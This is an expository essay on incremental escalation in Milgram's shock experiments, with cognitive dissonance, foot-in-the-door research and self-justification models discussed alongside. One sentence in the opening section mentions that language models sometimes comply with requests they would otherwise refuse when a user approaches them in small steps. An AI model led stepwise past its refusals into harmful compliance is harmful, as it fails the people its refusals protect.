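# Incremental escalation and self-justification in obedience experiments

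## Milgram's shock procedure and its thirty steps, 1961 to 1965

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer to give another man electric shocks, each slightly stronger than the last, and Milgram recorded how far the volunteer went before refusing. Milgram took care to hide from the volunteers that the shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. In the best-known versions, nearly two thirds of the volunteers went to the end of the scale.

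One explanation of that result emphasizes the gradual increase in voltage more than the experimenter's authority. He asked for 15 volts, then 30, then 45, and only gradually reached dangerous levels. On this account, each shock committed the volunteer to the next, because stopping at 300 volts would have meant admitting that 285 was already wrong. Milgram himself proposed a version of this idea in 1974, and psychologists still dispute how much of his result it explains. In the 2020s, a similar question arose about language models, which sometimes comply with a request they would otherwise refuse when a user works towards it in small steps.

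### The procedure as the teacher met it

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes sessions with 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns. They included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, were paid $4.50 for coming, and believed they had joined a study of memory. Each man met the experimenter, a stern biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, and a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer. The two drew slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner, but both slips read "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

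The teacher read out a list of word pairs, then repeated the first word of each pair with four possible partners. The learner pressed a switch to show his choice, following a script with about three wrong answers for every right one. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. He had to announce the voltage before he pressed the switch, which made it hard to lose track of the level.

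The generator had thirty switches in a row, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Each group of four had a printed label, from Slight Shock up to Danger: Severe Shock, and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The steps form a graded series, a sequence of demanded acts in which each is only slightly worse than the one before.

Before the session began, the experimenter gave the teacher a real 45-volt shock from the third switch. The teacher had to imagine how the other levels felt. He then worked through a practice list of ten words, on which he gave seven shocks and reached 105 volts. Every teacher had therefore already gone through the first seven steps once when the counted series started again at 15 volts.

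If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a prod, a scripted instruction to continue. There were four:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on"
2. "The experiment requires that you continue"
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue"
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on"

The script told the experimenter to use the four prods in order, start again from the first each time the teacher balked, and end the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, a statistical synthesis of the experiments, note that the experimenter often goes beyond these prods on the tape recordings. The psychologist Stephen Gibson found three sessions of a later version in which the experimenter responded to a teacher's attempt to stop by leaving the room, apparently to speak to the learner. The published prods probably understate the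 pressure on some teachers.

### Two versions of the learner's protest

Descriptions of "the Milgram experiment" often mix two versions, and specialists disagree about which is the famous one. Russell (2010), in *Looking back*, a history based on Milgram's archive at Yale, says it is the first official condition, which Milgram published in 1963. Haslam and colleagues say it is the next condition, in which the learner cries out.

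In the 1963 version, the learner makes no sound during the first nineteen shocks and answers by signal light. At 300 volts he pounds on the wall and stops answering. He pounds again at 315, and after that he neither pounds nor answers. The experimenter tells the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer and go on.

The later version has recorded speech, with a grunt at 75 volts, a spoken complaint at 120, and a demand for release at 150. *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) uses this version to introduce the project. The table compares the two versions and gives the results of the 1963 version in the last column. A teacher's break-off point is the step at which he refuses to go on, which Milgram recorded as the last shock he gave.

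| Label and voltage | Learner, 1963 version | Learner, spoken-protest version | Last shock given, 1963 version (40 teachers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight Shock, 15–60 | No protest | No protest | 0 |
| Moderate Shock, 75–120 | No protest | Grunts from 75; shouts at 120 that the shocks are becoming painful | 0 |
| Strong Shock, 135–180 | No protest | Groans at 135; demands release at 150; cries at 180 that he cannot stand the pain | 0 |
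| Very Strong Shock, 195–240 | No protest | Goes on demanding release | 0 |
| Intense Shock, 255–300 | Pounds on the wall at 300, then stops answering | Screams in agony by 270; refuses at 300 to answer any more | 5, all at 300 |
| Extreme Intensity Shock, 315–360 | Pounds at 315, then silence | Screams violently at 315; silence after 330 | 8: four at 315, two at 330, one at 345, one at 360 |
| Danger: Severe Shock, 375–420 | Silence | Silence | 1, at 375 |
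| XXX, 435–450 | Silence | Silence | 26, all at 450 |

The difference matters for any argument about small steps, because the learner's protests break up an otherwise smooth increase in shock level. A breakpoint is a visible change in kind within a series that gives a person a reason to stop there and not earlier. In the 1963 version, the first breakpoint comes two thirds of the way up. The spoken version has several, and the clearest is the learner's demand for release at the tenth switch. According to an article in The Psychologist, a teacher's response at that point strongly indicated whether he would go to the end.

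Nearly as many teachers went to 450 volts in the first version with spoken protests (25 of 40) as in the 1963 version (26 of 40). Those 25 men each pressed twenty more switches after the learner had asked to be let out.

### The 1963 results, and the figure of 65 per cent

All 40 men in the 1963 version gave the 300-volt shock. Fourteen refused at some point after that, and 26, or 65 per cent, obeyed fully, pressing the last switch in the series. Milgram had asked fourteen Yale psychology students to predict how 100 people would behave, and on average they expected about one to press the last switch.

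Nine of the fourteen refusals came immediately after one of the two shocks that set off the learner's pounding. The printed label also changes between those two shocks, from Intense to Extreme Intensity, so the wording could have stopped some of the first five people who refused. But in Milgram's pilot sessions, where the learner did not protest, virtually everyone went past every label to the end, which counts against this explanation.

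Many of those who continued were visibly strained. Men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Milgram later asked the teachers how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale whose top score, 14, meant "extremely painful". The average answer was 13.42, so most of them had evidently not convinced themselves that the shocks were mild.

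The 65 per cent figure comes from one condition with 40 men. Milgram ran 23 conditions, changing such things as the distance to the learner or the number of experimenters. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in the pooled conditions, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the end. The rate varied widely between conditions. When the participant only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the last shock. When the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 did. The pooled rate is a poor estimate of how obedient people are in general, because it depends on which conditions Milgram happened to run, but it is a better estimate than 65 per cent.

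### Why the shocks rose by steps

Milgram needed a number for each participant, so he scored each session by the highest switch the teacher pressed in the graded series, from 0 for a man who refused to give the first shock to 30 for one who gave them all. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram says he chose electric shocks partly because people easily understand that they come in grades. Participants could then refuse earlier or later in the sequence of commands, "providing the needed measure".

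In the pilot sessions without protests, nearly every teacher went "blithely to the end of the board", so the scale was of little use for comparing them. Milgram added the learner's protests to create resistance, so that teachers would stop at different points and their scores would spread out.

The steps may also have been meant to increase obedience. Russell followed the design through Milgram's papers and found that the machine grew from 9 switches in an early sketch to 10, then 12, then 30. In a research proposal of January 1961, Milgram asked whether someone who wants to maximise obedience should tell people the worst at the outset, "or is compliance best extracted piecemeal?" Russell takes the growing number of switches as a sign that Milgram favoured the second answer. Other changes also suggest that he wanted to raise obedience. Jarrett (2010), in *Milgram's personal archive reveals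 how he created the 'strongest obedience situation'*, a summary of the archive work, mentions that Milgram replaced the label "LETHAL" on the last switch with "XXX". *Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments* (2011), the journal version of that work, concludes that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure until he was confident of a high rate of obedience. But he could also have added switches to measure obedience more precisely, and Russell quotes no note in which Milgram gives his reason.

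Milgram never tested whether the small steps themselves increased obedience, although his own question called for that comparison. Every condition that he scored by maximum voltage used the graded series. Haslam and colleagues coded the conditions on fourteen properties, including the learner's closeness, the experimenter's presence and pressure from other teachers, but they did not code the size or number of steps because these never varied. The experimenter never ordered a group to start at 300 volts or to climb in five large jumps. The results therefore cannot show whether the small steps added thirty percentage points to obedience or none.

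In a condition called "Carte blanche", the teacher chose the shock level himself, and only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. So people kept raising the shock when told to, not merely because small steps were available. But this condition removed the order to escalate and kept the same switches, so it cannot show whether the order would have worked as well with fewer, larger steps.

### Cognitive dissonance and self-justification

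The idea that each shock committed the teacher to the next draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. People reduce it by changing a belief or their conduct, but they can't undo past acts, so it is often easier to change their opinion of those acts. Self-justification means reducing the discomfort by treating one's past acts as right, which makes it harder to stop repeating them.

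Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, put the theory to a test that became its standard example. Take a person who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. Let D stand for everything that clashes with his statement, and C for everything that gives him a reason to have made it, such as a payment or a threat. The total dissonance then depends on the ratio

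D / (D + C)

A bigger payment raises C and so lowers the ratio. This leads to the odd-looking prediction that a payment barely large enough to get him to lie should change his mind the most.

The participants were male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant, actually a student he had hired, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He paid one group $1 for this and another $20. A control group told nobody anything. Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

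| Group (20 students each) | Average enjoyment rating |
|---|---|
| Control, no lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |

The $1 group differed significantly from both of the others. Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the students paid $1 had persuaded themselves by arguing harder, but raters who listened to the recorded conversations found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more convincing. The analysis leaves out eleven students who had grown suspicious, refused the money or revealed the deception, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. These exclusions could have affected the result, since only 20 people were left in each group.

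On the shock generator, C and D both started small and grew, which pushed the ratio in opposite directions. The first few shocks took almost no pressure to obtain, so C was small, but the teacher also had little to feel bad about at 15 volts, so D was small too. By 300 volts D was large, but the teacher also had firm orders from a scientist at Yale, which on Festinger and Carlsmith's reasoning should have reduced his need to believe the shocks were right. Many teachers used those orders as their excuse, and a typical reply in Milgram's interviews was "I was just doing what I was told". Others said that the learner was so stupid and stubborn that he deserved it, which sounds much more like self-justification.

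The Stanford experiment also measured an opinion only once, after a single lie. The $1 students were not later asked to tell a bigger lie, so the experiment left open whether a small act makes people more willing to commit a larger one.

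## Foot-in-the-door research, from 1966 to its replications

Festinger and Carlsmith asked students to tell a single lie. Seven years later, in *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested whether agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. They found that it did, and named this the foot-in-the-door effect.

Psychologists have since run hundreds of experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect. They compare people who received a small request first with people who did not, a comparison Milgram never made. In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert used the effect to explain obedience in Milgram's experiments. Whether his explanation is reasonable depends on what produces the effect and on how closely doing a stranger a favour resembles obeying an order to hurt one.

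### The two experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser began by telephoning housewives to ask whether several men from a consumer organisation could come into the house and list and classify all the household products there. According to Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, only around 22 per cent of women agreed when they had received no earlier call, compared with 53 per cent of those who had been called three days before with a few questions about the soap they used.

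These women may have trusted the organisation more because they already knew it. To control for this, Freedman and Fraser added two groups who received an earlier call but answered no questions.

| Earlier call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The caller only described the organisation | 28% |
| The woman agreed to answer questions, but the caller put the interview off | 33% |
| The woman answered the questions | 53% |

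Familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because the women in the 28 per cent group had also heard of the organisation and spoken to its caller. Those in the 33 per cent group agreed to answer the questions but were not asked them. Neither rate was significantly above 22 per cent, so most of the effect seems to have come from actually answering the questions, though the experiment can't exclude a small effect of agreement alone.

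In the other, more famous experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people who lived beside a road to accept a large safe-driving billboard in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of them for something much easier, either to put up a small sign or to sign a petition. The subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful, which gave four combinations. A control group received no earlier request. The table shows how many people in each group agreed to the billboard.

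| Subject of the earlier request | Small sign | Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 76.0% (19 of 25) | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| Keeping California beautiful | 47.6% (10 of 21) | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| No earlier request | 16.7% (4 of 24) | |

The person who asked about the billboard acted as though he had no connection to the earlier visitor, which makes it hard to explain the result by a sense of obligation to one particular person. But the experiment compared residents who had received an earlier visit only with residents who had not. No group had a visitor who simply chatted about road safety, so the billboard experiment relies on the telephone experiment to rule out the effect of mere contact.

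Compliance rates for three of the four combinations were within half a percentage point of one another. Matching only the subject or only the task produced no more compliance than matching neither. This is odd if the small request worked by strengthening people's views on road safety, because a petition about the beauty of California has nothing to do with road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested a broader change, in which someone who complies becomes in his own eyes "the kind of person who does this sort of thing".

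A post on the teaching site of Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, points out that many retellings get a detail of the study wrong. Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who had received the small request, whether or not they had agreed to it, and did not publish how many had. Counting everyone was the right choice because people who agree to one request are probably more agreeable to begin with, so dropping the refusers would have inflated the effect. But without the number who agreed, readers can't tell how many of the people behind the 76 per cent had put up the small sign.

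### Why later effects are smaller

Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, cites Freedman and Fraser for its claim that the technique "often doubles or even triples" agreement. That fairly describes their results but not later ones. Three teams published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments, between 1983 and 1986. Effect sizes in such analyses tend to be low, according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), and no later researcher has obtained an effect as large as the original.

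The billboard and telephone results can be compared using the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the small request fully determines whether people agree to the large one. In the billboard experiment, comparing the best combination with the control group gives 0.59, which is very large for a two-minute favour a fortnight earlier. The telephone experiment gives about 0.3, if the groups were of equal size.

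Part of the gap arises because the famous figure, 76 per cent, comes from the most successful of four combinations. Across all four, 49 of 88 people agreed, or 56 per cent. The groups were also so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 57 to 89 per cent for the best group and from 7 to 36 per cent for the control group. When many researchers run small experiments, a spectacular result usually overstates the real effect.

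The averages also include experiments in which the effect had little chance to appear. In some, researchers paid people for the small favour, which weakens the effect. In others, most people would have agreed to the large request anyway. The averages are therefore poor estimates of the technique's effect under good conditions, though they are a useful caution against assuming that any small request will work.

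Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) directly replicated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again ten years later. In 2003, the small request raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. Compliance also dropped over time. So the effect can fail even in a direct replication, and a strong result from California in the 1960s may not carry over to another country or decade.

A related technique, door-in-the-face, has replicated better. The requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then retreats to what he really wants. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked people to take young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17 per cent agreed. When they first asked for two hours a week over two years, 50 per cent agreed to the zoo trip. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology,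 describes a replication with 410 people on a campus in Cologne that found almost the same pattern. The usual explanation is that people feel they should answer one concession with another. This bears on Milgram's private question about whether to tell people the worst at the outset. An extreme opening demand need not make people refuse a later, smaller one, but the technique drops the extreme demand, and Milgram wanted people to reach it.

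### Self-perception

Psychologists most often explain the foot-in-the-door effect with self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem set out in 1967. According to the theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and they need not feel any discomfort to do so. Dolinski gives the example of a woman who decides that she must like soap operas because she watches them every day. If a research company were paying her to watch, she would have no reason to conclude that. Similarly, a housewife who answers questions about soap without payment or pressure may decide that she is a helpful person, and so agree to the larger request when it comes.

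Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir (1979) tested the effect of payment. They telephoned people to ask for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, someone else called and asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had helped without pay, 64.3 per cent agreed, compared with 33.3 per cent of the paid group and 45 per cent of a control group that had received no earlier call.

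Seymour Uranowitz (1975) found something similar without using money. A man in a supermarket asked women to guard his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost, which he said was either a dollar bill or his wallet. A few minutes later, a second stranger dropped a parcel. In the dollar group, 80 per cent of the women told her she had dropped it, compared with 45 per cent in the wallet group and 35 per cent of women who had guarded nothing. Anyone would guard a bag for a man who had lost his wallet, so a woman who did so had little reason to see herself as especially helpful.

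These results fit self-perception theory, but cognitive dissonance theory also predicts that payment will weaken the effect. Dissonance depends on discomfort, though, and the small request causes hardly any, because five minutes of talk about pedestrian safety conflicts with nobody's principles. The foot-in-the-door effect therefore doesn't seem to need self-justification, and other evidence is needed to show that people continue because they are defending what they have already done.

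If people learn from their own compliance, they should also learn from their own refusals. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this by telephone in *To comply or not comply* (1975). First, 30 people received a request to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would accept, and 32 received a request to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked them to answer 30 questions. Agreement was 51.9 per cent after the small request and 21.9 per cent after the large one, compared with 33.3 per cent among people with no earlier call. In Cialdini's zoo experiment, refusing a large request instead made people more likely to agree to a smaller one, probably because the same person made both requests and visibly backed down.

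The theory has less support when researchers measure self-image directly. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) asked people for five to ten minutes of help in preparing an experiment. A questionnaire then asked them, among other things, how altruistic they were, and finally they were asked to take part in a long experiment. The small favour raised both altruism ratings and agreement, but people who now thought themselves more altruistic agreed no more often than the control group. The extra agreement came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

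Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of only one experiment that had found the whole chain, from agreeing to a first request, to a changed self-image, to agreeing to a second request. Jerry Burger and David Caldwell (2003) had a confederate ask people to write a short statement supporting the homeless. Those who did so rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire immediately afterwards, and the rating predicted whether they agreed, several days later, to help the homeless again. Dolinski suspects that the questionnaire itself may have created the new self-image by making people think about their character.

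His main objection concerns the time between requests, which averaged 4.4 days across the experiments in one of the meta-analyses. To see what happens during that time, he had 12 Polish students keep a diary of every request they received, and another 12 send a text message after each one. The diary group recorded about 9 requests a day and agreed to 76 per cent of them, while the text-message group recorded about 12 and agreed to 62 per cent. Over 4.4 days, that makes 40 to 50 other requests and between 10 and 20 refusals. It is hard to see why answering a few questions about soap should have a lasting effect on how a woman sees herself when so many other decisions follow. Two dozen students are a small sample for estimating exact numbers, but the argument would hold even if the numbers were off by half.

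Dolinski has suggested a revised explanation, in which people may not think about an easy favour when they do it. When they get the large request, they hesitate, remember that they recently did something similar, find no outside reason for it, and only then conclude that they are the sort of person who does such things.

### Consistency, private and public

A simpler explanation is that some people dislike acting inconsistently. Remembering that they agreed last time would be enough to make them agree again, even if their opinion of themselves hadn't changed. Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom (1995) measured this dislike with a questionnaire, the preference for consistency scale. Later, a caller asked some participants to spend 60 seconds answering three questions about television, then immediately asked them to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. Others received only the second request.

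| Preference for consistency | After the small request | Large request only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% (45 of 66) | 71% (49 of 69) |
| High | 66% (33 of 50) | 50% (27 of 54) |

The small request helped only with people who scored high. Without it, these people were harder to recruit than the others, and the three questions only raised them to the same level. The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests, because with groups of this size, a difference of 16 points in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

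Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) tested the same idea differently, by including children too young to reason from their past behaviour to their future behaviour. They asked some children to donate one of six toy coupons to poor children. A day or two later, every child could either play with toys or do a dull sorting task for children in hospital. The earlier gift made no difference to this choice at ages 5 and 6, but a clear difference at 10 and 11. This result fits both self-perception and a need for consistency, but it supports them only indirectly, because older children differ from younger ones in many other ways.

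People may also want to look consistent to others. Isenberg and Brauer, in their encyclopedia article *Commitment and Consistency*, distinguish this from wanting to be consistent in one's own eyes, and note that public commitments bind people more than private ones. If the wish to impress the requester were the main cause, the effect should disappear when the second requester can't know about the first request. The billboard experiment is evidence against this, and a street experiment by Dolinski is clearer evidence. A young man asked passers-by the way to Zubrzyckiego Street, which did not exist in that city, so they could only think for a moment and apologise. A hundred metres further on, a young woman asked them to watch her heavy bag while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of the people who had tried to help the man, 58 per cent agreed, compared with 34 per cent of those who had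 not met him.

Nobody in that experiment could have agreed in order to look consistent to the woman. The result also complicates the 1966 finding about agreement without action, because an honest but unsuccessful attempt to help was enough to increase later compliance.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and meta-analyses and concluded that no single process explains their results. He listed self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, attributions (people's explanations of behaviour) and reactance (the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom). He argued that the result depends on how these combine in a particular situation. That is probably true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a psychologist can explain almost any result afterwards by choosing among six processes, some of which work against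 others.

### When the same person asks again

Reactance matters most when the same person makes a second, larger request immediately after the first. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, took people who had agreed to a small request and gave them a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. Compared with a control group that received only the large request, people agreed less often when the same person asked again immediately and more often in the other three conditions.

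In Milgram's experiment, the same experimenter made up to thirty requests, each immediately after the last. If the foot-in-the-door result of Chartrand and colleagues held generally, we would expect the early shocks to have made people less willing to give the later ones.

The foot-in-the-door effect can still occur when the same person makes both requests without a delay, although these conditions are unfavourable to it. In the 1995 consistency experiment, the caller made both requests in one conversation, and people with a high preference for consistency still agreed more often. Peter Reingen (1978) collected for a heart charity on a university campus and did much better when he first asked students a few survey questions about the organisation. Isenberg and Brauer say only that a new requester and a longer gap generally improve the rate of agreement.

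Personality seems to determine the outcome in some of these cases. In *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001) studied how preference for consistency relates to a reversed effect, in which doing the small favour makes people less likely to do the large one. A group average can hide this reversal, since some people may feel bound by what they have just done while others feel they have done their share.

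### Several small requests in a row

Nearly all these experiments use only two requests, one small and one large. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues (2013) came a little closer to a series of requests. A young woman stopped men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey on eating habits and post it back. She first asked some of them eight quick questions about odd jobs around the house. Half of these men got questions that nearly everyone would answer with yes, such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit. The other half got questions that nearly everyone would answer with no, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater.

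Thirty per cent of the men agreed to the survey when she asked for it directly, compared with 60 per cent of those who had first said no eight times and 83 per cent of those who had first said yes eight times. All the differences were statistically significant. The effect is large, and the same person again made both requests without delay.

Dolinski questions why the researchers counted promises when they could easily have counted the surveys returned by post. They also had no group with neutral questions, so it is unclear whether saying yes increased later agreement or saying no reduced it. The experiment is also limited as evidence about graded series, because the eight questions did not become more demanding and no group answered just one. It shows that repeating yes makes another yes more likely, but not that eight steps work better than one.

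Dolinski tentatively suggests that repeating a response makes it more available than the others, much as a habit does. If so, the effect should disappear by the next day. This mechanism would not require people to change their self-image or justify their past acts, and it would fit a procedure in which each demand immediately follows the last.

The requests did escalate in a telephone survey study by Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig (1991), which asked questions that many people refuse to answer, such as those about income or watching pornographic films. When the interviewer began with personal but less invasive questions, willingness to answer the sensitive ones rose by a double-digit percentage. Each answer was a small disclosure similar to the next, so the sequence is closer to Milgram's series of switches than a petition followed by a billboard is. But respondents disclosed only their own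 information, whereas Milgram's participants believed they were shocking someone else.

### Small requests and ordered shocks

Milgram's shock series resembles foot-in-the-door in its shape, but differs on most other points.

| | Foot-in-the-door experiments | Milgram's shock series |
|---|---|---|
| Request or order | A request that people are free to refuse | An order, with four prods for those who hesitate |
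| Delay | None to two weeks | Only as long as the learner takes over the next question |
| Requester | Often a different person the second time | The same experimenter throughout |
| Number of steps | Usually one small request and one large one | Thirty, each 15 volts above the last |
| Harm to a third person | None | Apparent pain, and in some versions a demand to be let out |
| Comparison group | People who receive only the large request | None |

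The experimenter's orders are a serious problem for the self-perception explanation. Like the people with $1.50, a man who gives a shock because a scientist told him to has an outside reason for it and need not conclude anything about himself. Isenberg and Brauer note that small requests work better when the requester explicitly says that people are free to refuse. In Milgram's fourth prod, the experimenter told teachers that they had no other choice. Still, a teacher who had not yet hesitated had heard none of the prods. The early shocks may have felt more like his own decision, and self-perception would have had to take effect at that stage.

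The difference in delay favours Milgram's procedure more than it first appears. Dolinski's objection that people meet many other requests in 4.4 days doesn't apply in a laboratory where no other request comes between 285 volts and 300. James Cantrill and David Seibold (1986) proposed that people judge how demanding a request is by comparing it with a similar one they have recently fulfilled. Dolinski finds this implausible for ordinary favours, because he doubts that anyone would make the comparison after several days and with a different requester. The explanation is more plausible in Milgram's procedure, where a teacher about to press the twentieth switch could hardly avoid comparing it with the nineteenth.

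Foot-in-the-door researchers try to explain why people make a big jump, such as from answering a few questions about soap to allowing a search of their house. Milgram's series of shocks had no such jump. Teachers may have continued because each shock looked much like the one before, even if they felt no commitment to their earlier acts.

The harm matters most for self-justification. In all of these experiments, the person who agrees gives up his own time or privacy, or puts up with an ugly front yard. He has nothing to feel guilty about and so nothing to justify, whereas a teacher at 300 volts had a great deal to justify. That could make earlier steps influence the teacher much more than they influence people in any experiment with surveys and signs. The harm could also weaken their influence, since a man who has come to think of himself as helpful has both the experimenter and the learner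 to help, and the learner wants him to stop.

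## Why small steps might bind people: explanations from 1974 to 1981

Milgram published a full theory of his results in 1974, more than a decade after the last session. In *Obedience to Authority*, he discussed the small steps in a single paragraph, which attributed their effect to the teacher's need to justify the harm he had already done. Gilbert argued in 1981 that the teacher goes on because no shock differs enough from the one before to give him a reason to stop, an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt.

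Both explanations imply that a man who would refuse to start at 450 volts might still reach it in 15-volt steps, so that result would not show which is right. Their predictions differ about what would happen if a new teacher took over halfway or the voltage suddenly jumped, and about what people would think afterwards of the shocks they gave.

### Milgram's argument from past shocks

Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. He then asked what keeps them there when part of them wants to leave. He called the answers "binding factors", and the first on his list was the sequential nature of the action. The argument goes like this:

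1. After the first instructions, the experimenter never asks for a new kind of act. He only asks the teacher to carry on with what he is already doing.
2. As the shocks become more painful, the teacher needs to justify to himself the ones he has given.
3. If he breaks off, he has to tell himself, "Everything I have done to this point is bad".
4. If he goes on, he can keep treating the earlier shocks as acceptable. Each new shock relieves the discomfort left by the last.
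5. Each new shock also gives him more to justify, so the pull to continue grows.

Milgram doesn't state the fifth step, but without it the argument would explain only why people repeat an act, not why they move on to a worse one.

The third step is the weakest. A teacher who stops at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, can say he had no reason to stop before then, without admitting that his earlier shocks were wrong. He loses that excuse once he gives the next shock. By 300 volts, a man who has ignored several protests would find it hard to explain why he stopped at this one and not an earlier one.

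The argument also fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory. Milgram writes that people experience the acts they perform under command as "virtually guiltless, however inhumane they may be", but people who feel no guilt have nothing to justify. Milgram could answer that the shift into the agentic state was seldom complete, since he compares that state in his laboratory to a light doze and treats every sign of tension as evidence that the experimenter's authority had partly failed. In that case, self-justification could affect only the teachers who still felt some responsibility. The need to justify earlier shocks might explain why the men who sweated and argued went on, but not why the calm ones did.

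Milgram's other binding factors don't depend on small steps. The teacher has promised to help, and refusing would mean telling a scientist to his face that he is not fit to run his own experiment. To show how strong this inhibition is, Milgram invites readers to greet a professor or priest they respect by his first name. He also describes an anxiety that builds up as the teacher thinks about disobeying and almost vanishes once he disobeys. These pressures would also act on a man told to start at 450 volts. Milgram doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes, so his book is poor support for the claim that self-justification was the main one.

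### An illustration with numbers

Milgram summed up his theory in an inequality. People obey as long as the binding factors, B, exceed the strain of obeying, s, minus whatever they do to relieve that strain, r:

B > s − r

He put no numbers into it. The following ones are invented, purely to illustrate how small steps could matter.

Suppose that switch n does n units of harm, and that this is also the net strain on the teacher who has to press it. Defying the experimenter costs him 10 units, and each shock he has already given adds j units to the cost of stopping. At switch n he has given n − 1 shocks, so he refuses as soon as

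n > 10 + j(n − 1)

| Added cost of stopping per earlier shock (j) | Graded series from 15 volts | Asked for switch 30 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses at switch 11 (165 volts) | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Refuses at switch 20 (300 volts) | Refuses |
| 1 | Never refuses | Refuses |

With j = 0.5, switch 19 does 19 units of harm and the penalty for stopping there is 10 + 9 = 19, so the teacher presses it. At switch 20 the harm is 20 and the penalty is only 19.5, so he refuses. With j = 1, the penalty is always 9 units above the harm, so he never refuses. A teacher asked to start at switch 30 has no earlier shocks to justify, so the harm is 30, the penalty is only 10, and he refuses whatever the value of j.

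A small difference in j, which measures how much a man's past acts bind him, can have a large effect. At 0.6 he refuses at switch 24 (360 volts), but at 0.7 he continues to 450 volts. Two men who differ only slightly in j could therefore be classed one as "obedient" and the other as "defiant", which is a reason not to treat these as two types of person.

It is less clear that the size of the steps matters. Suppose j is 1 and the experimenter raises the shock six switches at a time. If one 90-volt shock binds the teacher no more than one 15-volt shock would, he presses switch 6 but refuses switch 12, because the harm is 12 and the difficulty of stopping is only 11. If it binds him as much as the six shocks it replaced, the difficulty of stopping at switch 12 is 16, and he goes on to the end. Milgram doesn't say whether people need to justify the number of their acts or the total harm, so his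 argument leaves open whether thirty small steps bind people more than five large ones.

A different rule makes the teacher behave exactly like the man with j = 1, without any self-justification. The economist George Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, used Milgram's experiment to show how a series of small errors can add up to a large one. Akerlof assumes that the discomfort of an act depends on how far it departs from what the person did before. In the illustration, each switch is then only one unit worse than the last, which never exceeds the 10 units of discomfort from defying the experimenter. The teacher would refuse switch 30 at the outset, because it would be 30 units worse than doing nothing.

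### Gilbert and the missing breakpoint

Gilbert made a similar point ten years before Akerlof, in an article about the graded series of shocks. He argued that teachers start to comply before they can see what complying will involve. Hardly anyone minds giving 15 volts, and the foot-in-the-door effect may make teachers more willing to give the next few shocks. By the time the learner is plainly suffering, the teacher may want to stop, but he finds no breakpoint that would justify refusing to give 300 volts after giving 285.

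Milgram argues that the teacher avoids that question because he fears the answer, that 285 volts was wrong too. In Gilbert's account, the teacher might readily admit this but still have nothing to point to, for himself or the experimenter, as a reason for changing his mind now.

Small steps could still bind teachers who saw from the switch labels where the series led, because they did not know that the experimenter would insist on continuing after the learner asked to be released. Many of them probably didn't expect to reach the upper switches, since they had to give shocks only for wrong answers.

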